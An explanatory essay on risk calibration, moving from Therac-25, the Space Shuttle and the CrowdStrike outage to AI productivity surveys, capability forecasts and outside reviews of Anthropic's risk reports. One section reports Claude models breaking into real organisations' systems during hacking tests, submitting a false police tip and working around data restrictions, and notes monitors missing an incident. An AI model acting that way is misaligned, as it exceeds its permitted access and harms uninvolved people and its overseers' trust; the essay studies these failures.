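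After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a faulty microswitch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) safer. Leveson and Turner report that a clinic's machine in Yakima, Washington, which was modified in September 1985, injured a patient that December.

AECL told the Yakima clinic in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. It gave a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the same assurance after an overdose in March. No one found a software problem until after a second overdose at Tyler in April. The claimed 100,000-fold improvement depended on AECL having found the right cause, and the calculation apparently didn't account for the possibility that it hadn't.

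After the accidents, AECL repeated the safety analysis with software included. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that the company assumed one failure per 10,000 hours for every type of software error. If the 1983 figures were also hourly, that rate would be ten million times the probability AECL had earlier assigned to selecting the wrong energy. The sidebar compares using one rate for all software errors to assuming that every part of a car fails equally often.

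An outside consultant inspected the code but could not establish high confidence in two of its most important functions, so AECL added hardware safeguards that worked independently of the computer, rather than relying on the new figure alone. These safeguards can protect patients even if the estimated software failure rate is badly wrong. However, in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. In those systems, a software fault could also disable the backup.

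### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. In his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the lowest. Feynman noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

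The shuttles flew 135 times. NASA lost two of them, Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia in 2003. That is about one loss per 68 flights.

| Assumed risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.00135 | about 1 in 1.1 million |

Two losses are too few for a precise estimate. If the risk was constant, any risk from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 20 would be reasonably consistent with the record. The engineers' figure is within that range, but the managers' figure is far outside it.

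Feynman asked engineers for their estimates after the Challenger accident, which may have made some of them more pessimistic. The later flights are therefore a fairer test. The shuttle flew 110 more times, with one loss, and a risk of 1 in 100 implies 1.1 losses. The test isn't perfect, because NASA had changed the shuttle's design in the meantime.

The engineers may also have been too optimistic about the early flights. According to collectSPACE, a space history website, NASA's safety office later estimated that the risk of a catastrophic accident was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. By that estimate, the engineers' figure was about ten times too low and the managers' was about 10,000 times too low.

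NASA's analysts knew about both Shuttle losses when they made the later estimates, so those estimates are not an independent check. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA paper, describes the general method of applying a recent risk model and knowledge from 30 years of flights to earlier stages of the programme. The results fit the record reasonably well. They imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, with about a one in four chance of one loss or none.

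Some of the more realistic estimates came from records of other rockets. Feynman describes a range safety officer who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier launches had failed, about 1 in 25. The officer thought that special care might reduce the risk to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. Carrying a crew is a good reason to take more care, but the officials' objection is not evidence that extra care makes a rocket thousands of times safer.

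NASA had access to much better estimates than the one its managers used. An outsider who asked only for the official figure would have received the least accurate estimate.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Feynman also found that NASA often accepted a known risk because earlier shuttles had flown with it and returned safely. The shuttles had completed 24 flights without a loss before Challenger's last launch, but that was weak evidence that the risk was low.

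If flights fail independently, each with probability *p*, the probability of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. With any higher *p*, *n* flights would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 24 flights, the rule gives a bound of 12.5%, slightly above the exact answer of 11.7% because the rule overstates the bound when *n* is small. The clean record was therefore consistent with losing a shuttle about once every nine flights. Supporting the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

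The evidence for the Therac-25's safety was similarly weak. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if the software had never failed in that time, the rule of three would only have supported a failure rate below about one in 900 hours.

For some aircraft software, the target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To support that figure by testing, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running at once would still need about 340 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish such low failure rates.

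Butler and Finelli also examined ways to reduce testing. Engineers can fix bugs as they find them and use the falling failure rate to predict future reliability, but this still requires too much testing at such low rates. Separate teams can also write the same program, so that one version can take over when another fails. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours.

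But both teams may make the same mistake, perhaps by misreading an ambiguous requirement. If just 1% of each version's failures come from shared mistakes, the versions will fail together about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. Testing can't rule out shared mistakes at such low rates without running into the original problem.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly argues that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are fairly modest. Littlewood and a colleague, Lorenzo Strigini, have used a simple rule to explain why. Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the engineers had no useful information about its failure rate beforehand:

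chance of running another *s* hours without failure = *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 1% chance of lasting another 100,000. Engineers with other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about the code, can justify more confidence. Their estimate then depends on whether the proof covers everything that could go wrong. AECL's fault tree left out some possible causes of failure.

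### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices. CrowdStrike published a preliminary review within days and a root-cause analysis in August. According to the preliminary review, the company had trusted the update because it had tested this type of update in March, the new one had passed an automatic check, and four earlier updates of the same type had worked. Neither document includes a risk estimate made before the crash.

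Four successes are weak evidence of a low failure rate. Even if they had been independent trials under the same conditions, they would have been consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%.

The July update also differed from the four before it. The new type of update could refer to 21 pieces of data, but CrowdStrike's program supplied only 20. The first four updates accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it, and more updates like them would not have revealed the mismatch. The July update required a specific value, so the program tried to read data that wasn't there and crashed.

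The number of computers didn't make the record much more informative, because they all received the same faulty file and crashed for the same reason. For this kind of fault, a new update is closer to one trial than to 8.5 million. Together, 8.5 million devices run for three billion hours in about 15 days, but those hours could support a claim of one failure in a billion hours only if the devices failed independently.

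CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages, starting with a small share of computers. This limits the damage even when the company misjudges how likely an update is to fail.

### What reviews leave out

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year, and each company estimates that risk correctly. On average, one will have an accident. Its investigators will find that the company had called the accident very unlikely, and may conclude that it was overconfident. No one will investigate the other 999 companies, which made the same estimate. Post-incident reviews would therefore make well-calibrated estimates look much too low.

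Failures can still discredit more extreme estimates. If all 1,000 companies had correctly put the risk at one in a billion, the chance of even one accident among them would have been about one in a million. The managers' figure for the Shuttle is not credible for the same reason, and the Shuttle record also includes the 133 flights that returned safely.

Investigators also know that the accident happened, which can make it seem more predictable than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who were told an outcome rated it as having been more likely beforehand than those who weren't. The people who were told were mostly unaware that this had affected their judgement.

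A figure in a dated document is better evidence than someone's memory of having been worried, because hindsight can't change it. AECL wrote down its probabilities in 1983, for example, though hindsight can still affect how investigators explain them. Leveson and Turner acknowledge that they may have filtered the facts unintentionally, and that they had to infer much about AECL's software development from letters and other documents. They also warn against blaming an accident on a single cause.

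A company that investigates itself may also prefer to blame a faulty part, because that can be easier to admit than a fault in its whole approach to safety.

### AI tests with an open connection

AI companies test how well their models can hack by giving them practice targets on closed networks. In 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during such tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. The first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes this to a misunderstanding with the outside company that had built the tests. Neither company knew at the time that the models could reach the internet.

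Anthropic doesn't give an earlier probability for such an incident, so the cases can't be used to test how well calibrated its risk reports are. In these reports, AI companies argue how large the risks from their models are. But the company took for granted that the tests were isolated, and other precautions depended on this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on this one layer of defence. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

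Anthropic took months to discover the incidents. It found the first three in late July, when it searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. The earliest of these had happened in April. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August after discovering further records while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator.

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations the models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in. For several months, then, Anthropic could have sincerely reported that no such incident had happened. The 3/*n* rule gives false reassurance if failures go undetected.

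Anthropic's reviews are more informative than most in one respect, because the company also searched the records of tests in which nothing went wrong. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six (about one in 23,500) in which a model had broken into a real system. Reviewers reading a random 1% of those runs would have had a 94% chance of missing all six. Finding nothing in that sample would have been consistent with as many as 300 break-ins across all the runs.

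The company then searched about 481 million records from a much wider range of work. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly good evidence that there were few others, but the search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records that an initial scan had flagged. In a separate check, Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its work as taking place in a simulation.

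The low rate of break-ins may also understate how often the models would attack a real system if they had the opportunity. Anthropic simulated the circumstances and found that Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. The company is unsure how well these results apply outside a simulation, but they suggest that the incidents were rare mainly because the circumstances were rare. Its tests before release had never included an exercise with such mixed signs of being real and simulated, and they did not reveal behaviour this serious.

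Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches their developers' intentions. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it should not have relied on Claude's statements alone to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. AECL's first explanation had also been too favourable, but Anthropic corrected its own within six weeks.

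In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases of unintended actions by Claude in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some, the model worked around restrictions on data or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip in July while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). In at least this case, the problem was not a mistaken belief that the model was offline, but whoever set up the work presumably hadn't expected the model to submit something like that.

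Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four break-ins. The Philadelphia police took the false tip more seriously. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that they complained that they had not learned of it for months.

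## How accurately do AI developers and researchers judge AI's effects and progress?

People who build and study AI have tended to overestimate how much current tools speed up their work and to underestimate how capable later models would be. The evidence that they overestimate the speedup comes mainly from one randomised trial, whose headline result is now out of date. Scored forecasts of AI progress are the evidence that they underestimated later models, though some of those forecasts were close to right.

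### The trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the evaluator METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks in large, mature software projects. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the tasks averaged two hours each. The developers first listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

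| | Change in task time with AI | How METR calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts | −24% | Average forecast with AI (about 85 minutes) against the average without (about 112) |
| Developers' beliefs afterwards | −20% | One overall estimate from each developer, weighted by number of tasks |
| Forecasts of 34 economists | −39% | Average forecast |
| Forecasts of 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | Average forecast |
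| Measured result | +19% | Tasks with AI against tasks without, adjusted for difficulty |

The adjustment was necessary because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Without the adjustment, the tasks done with AI took 34% longer. The developers reported their own working times, but for the tasks where METR also had screen recordings, the two sources gave almost the same slowdown (25% and 24%).

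The study included so few developers that METR's 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' estimate afterwards was too favourable by 22 percentage points.

The outside experts knew the study's design and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown, and the least optimistic expected no change. All the experts were forecasting a single result, so their 88 errors aren't independent.

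The developers' estimates were too favourable overall, but they had some idea of which tasks AI would help with. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown was larger where they forecast smaller savings.

The developers worked for weeks with a tool that slowed them down and still believed it had helped. None of them did the same task with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison. When they used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. Some said this felt like less effort, which is easy to mistake for less time. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and they may have had good reasons to do so even if it was slower.

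The slowdown may not apply to other developers. The programmer Simon Willison notes that a quarter of the participants were faster with AI, and suspects that the tools take much longer to learn than most people expect. One participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI, but one person is very little evidence. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumes that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeat trials could plausibly find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, and the chance of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%.

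This is a serious objection to using the trial as evidence that AI slows developers down in general. It matters less for assessing how well these developers judged their own speed, because METR measured their beliefs and their times on the same work.

### Why a larger trial failed

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial had become unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to work without AI. METR had also cut developers' pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

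When METR (2026) surveyed the developers who did take part in the trial, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large benefit from AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. AI would cut the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

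In the raw results, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Even their measured times therefore depend partly on judgement.

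METR has since run a pilot in which everyone did the same task, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares two models, it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. But it avoids the problem that undermined the second trial, which was asking people to give up AI altogether.

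### What staff surveys can show

Because controlled trials have become difficult, companies often ask their staff how much AI helps. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

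Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build in one hour an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken ten. That is a tenfold speed-up, but if the chart wasn't important enough to build without AI, the researcher hasn't saved nine hours. METR suspects staff at Anthropic may have counted tasks like this in the company's surveys, which would make the reported gains too high.

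METR warns that even the lower figures may be exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, though they may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Another weakness is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

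The threefold speedup in the survey is equivalent to taking 67% less time, whereas the original developers in the second trial took 18% less. Some of the difference could be real, since the survey was later and covered other kinds of work, and the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. The two studies don't show how much of the rest is exaggeration.

The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, but the gap between how fast developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked is still a reason to distrust staff surveys. METR knows of only one study that has compared the two in the same people, its own trial of 16 developers, which found a gap of about 40 percentage points. Researchers can't safely correct a survey of other people using newer tools by subtracting 40 points.

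AI companies have relied on such surveys anyway. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% gain in productivity. METR notes that the surveys Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, while the one for its later Mythos model was a Slack poll of 130 people. Outside reviewers use staff surveys too, though METR also had internal performance data when it assessed the speed of research at Anthropic (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

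METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. This seems sensible, but METR has not tested whether managers' answers are more accurate.

### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated the abilities of future AI models. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, who included experts in fields such as AI and biological weapons, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

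| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Faster progress in language models would raise all the scores together, so the four results are closer to one surprise than to four. The forecasts were still far off, particularly the superforecasters'.

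The participants were too optimistic about at least one technology, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast of the amount captured in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend.

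A later survey is the best evidence that people can forecast AI progress well. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
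| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. These forecasters were predicting only about a year ahead, which is easier than predicting the Olympiad result was back in 2022. They were also an unusual group, mostly recruited through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and people who expect rapid progress will look like good forecasters in a year when progress is rapid.

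The respondents did worse on questions about risk and revenue. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risk in several areas during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time, though three forecasts are far too few to judge calibration. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, almost twice the forecast of $16 billion.

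The weapons forecast was too low mainly because respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Some also thought OpenAI would be reluctant to raise the rating. OpenAI decides its own ratings, so respondents had to predict the company's judgement as well as the technology.

Forecasts from 2026 may also turn out too low. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's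 Mythos. In less than three weeks, the longest time horizon had risen by more than four fifths of the increase expected by the end of the year.

The same panel had estimated twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be to society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, experts raised their estimates by an average of 0.2 points and superforecasters by 0.39. A well-calibrated forecaster should revise upwards about as much as downwards over time, because anyone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now. But one round of revisions is weak evidence of bias, because all the panellists were reacting to the same nine months of news.

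Future forecasts may be harder to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Can researchers predict their own experiments?

Risk reports sometimes depend on a researcher's judgement of how a change in training will affect a model. One way to test this judgement is to ask researchers to predict the results of experiments before they see them.

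*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test with 45 pairs of research ideas on five topics, including alignment. Five researchers with relevant experience judged which idea in each pair would work better, and the majority's answer counted. The majority was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as tossing a coin. An AI system built for the purpose was right for 29 pairs (64.4%). Guessing would do that well about 4% of the time, so the system probably had some real skill. The test was too small to show that the experts had none, since their true accuracy could plausibly have been as high as 63%.

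In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), safety researchers also often failed to predict the main results of six of their own experiments. Three or four people made predictions, including the one running the experiment.

Sometimes almost nobody expects an important result. Researchers found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by encouraging users to harm themselves. They called this emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours that they had asked people to predict the result before publishing it, and most had not expected it. The follow-up study *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes the respondents as experts and their surprise as a sign of an alarming gap in understanding.

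Evans called the survey small, and the case became well known partly because it was surprising, so we can't use it to estimate how often researchers are wrong. But it shows that a company could sincerely leave a danger out of its risk report because none of its experts had thought of it, much as AECL left software errors out of its analysis of the Therac-25.

### Why the direction of the error matters

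Overrating a tool and underrating future models can have opposite effects on a risk estimate. Suppose a company plans to tighten its security once AI doubles the speed of its research. If staff report a threefold speed-up when the real figure is 1.2, the company will tighten security too soon, which wastes money but doesn't leave it exposed. If the company expects the doubling to take three years and it takes one, the stronger models will arrive two years before the tighter security does.

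OpenAI's weapons rating is a real example of the second error. Someone who accepted the median forecast of 30% would have thought the rating would probably stay the same through 2025, and might have put off preparing for a rise.

People who overrate an AI safeguard can also underestimate risk. For example, a company that overestimates how many faults an AI reviewer catches will release more faulty code than it intends.

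The two errors don't reliably cancel out, because they affect different parts of a risk estimate. A company could overrate the AI system that monitors its models and underrate the next model that system will have to monitor. Both errors would make the risk look too small.

Catastrophes are too rare to score forecasts of them, so it is hard to know which forecasters to trust. Accuracy on other questions might be a clue, and participants in the 2022 tournament both answered short-term questions and estimated long-term risks, including human extinction. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long-term risks.

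## What have outside reviewers found in AI companies' own risk assessments?

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. In three of these reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low. But it judged the evidence in one report inadequate. In another report, Anthropic suggested that it hadn't crossed a warning threshold, but METR thought it might already have done so.

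METR could only judge whether the evidence supported each rating and whether the company had described that evidence fairly, because there have been no AI catastrophes to compare the ratings with.

### How a risk report reaches "very low"

A risk report starts by describing how serious harm could happen and ends by rating the risk in words. In its February 2026 report, for example, Anthropic began the chapter on automated research with the threat. It then described the relevant models, what they could do, how people used them and what precautions the company took, and finally assessed the overall risk.

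Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a more formal argument about misaligned models, built from eight main claims. One of these is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't noticed. Four narrower claims support it, each based on a different kind of evidence:

| Evidence | How likely Anthropic considers such a problem |
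|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to cause misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of these models' alignment | Unlikely |

Whether these four claims add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much the evidence overlaps. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that someone with none of this evidence would consider the problem as likely as not. If the four kinds of evidence are independent, their odds multiply:

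(20 ÷ 80) × (35 ÷ 65) × (35 ÷ 65) × (20 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.018

That is a probability of about 2%, but if all four depend on the same assumption, such as that models behave the same way in tests as in real use, it could be close to 20%. Anthropic lists this assumption among the report's limitations because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Another of the eight claims is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. AECL's analysis of the Therac-25 failed on this point. An outside reviewer can suggest threats that the company missed, but may overlook the same threats.

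The ratings would be clearer with numbers attached, but it would still be almost impossible to check their accuracy. Anthropic's August report covered about half a year. If "low" meant a 1% chance of catastrophe every half-year, it would take about 150 years without a catastrophe, or 300 half-years, to show that the risk was no higher than that.

### The 2025 pilot report

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published a trial report on Anthropic's models, as practice for reports that the company's safety policy might later require. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Two other Anthropic employees reviewed the report, as did METR, an outside organization.

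METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access METR had. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, the draft internal review and other internal evidence, and some employees answered questions in interviews. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the argument depended on. Anthropic removed a few technical details from the public version, and METR agreed that the reasons were good.

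METR assessed 16 claims in the report. It agreed with 14, mostly agreed with the other two, and found no problem serious enough to change the overall conclusion. However, it thought one supporting claim was imprecise, and that Anthropic might therefore be overconfident about how the models would behave and how reliably it could monitor them. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion.

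Anthropic changed the report in response to METR's review. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. The published report is therefore better evidence of how well Anthropic can assess risk with a reviewer's help than of how well it does so alone.

METR also used its terms loosely, calling the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later in the same review, apparently without meaning to distinguish the two. Ten months later, Anthropic changed its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" to show that the risk had increased. It's hard to tell how large that increase was if a careful reviewer could use either term for the same risk.

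### The February 2026 report

Anthropic's February 2026 report included a chapter on the risk that a model could automate research and development. Such a model could speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, before anyone was ready for it. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of this kind of catastrophe.

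METR reviewed the chapter with some non-public material and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Its main criticism was that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

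Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This matters more in a small survey, and the one published with Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents. If 19 randomly chosen employees all said that a model couldn't replace a researcher, up to about 15% of the whole staff could still disagree, and a company would want to know what those people had seen.

METR objected to Anthropic's argument as well as its evidence. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but METR thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. The disagreement over the next report was about this kind of acceleration.

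Despite its criticism, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field.

Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but it hadn't shown why. This matters for calibration because a company that reaches the right answer on weak evidence may get the next one wrong. The later evidence also couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

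METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, and indicators that would give earlier warning of faster progress. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR updated its review and said it expected the company to revise the public report along those lines. But the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* kept METR's main criticism, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

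METR published both reviews and advised readers to use the original review, because that one assessed the report as Anthropic first submitted it. METR (2026) did the same with Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, reviewing a version from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March. The earlier reviews let readers see how well the company did before it received any criticism.

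### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2 as apparently more powerful than the company's best public model. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems.

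In the public version of its risk assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

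The public and private statements don't contradict each other, but a reader would infer very different probabilities from them. Suppose Anthropic's best guess, after allowing for the estimate being too high, was 1.8, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.5. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there would be about a 30% chance that the true figure was above 2, which is much higher than "not yet" suggests.

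A factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

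In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give early warning, so a company can cross it while its current models are still unlikely to cause a disaster.

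METR published its review almost four months after the date the report covered. Mowshowitz had already complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even the report's one-month delay before publication was long at the current pace of progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, hadn't asked for one when Mowshowitz wrote.

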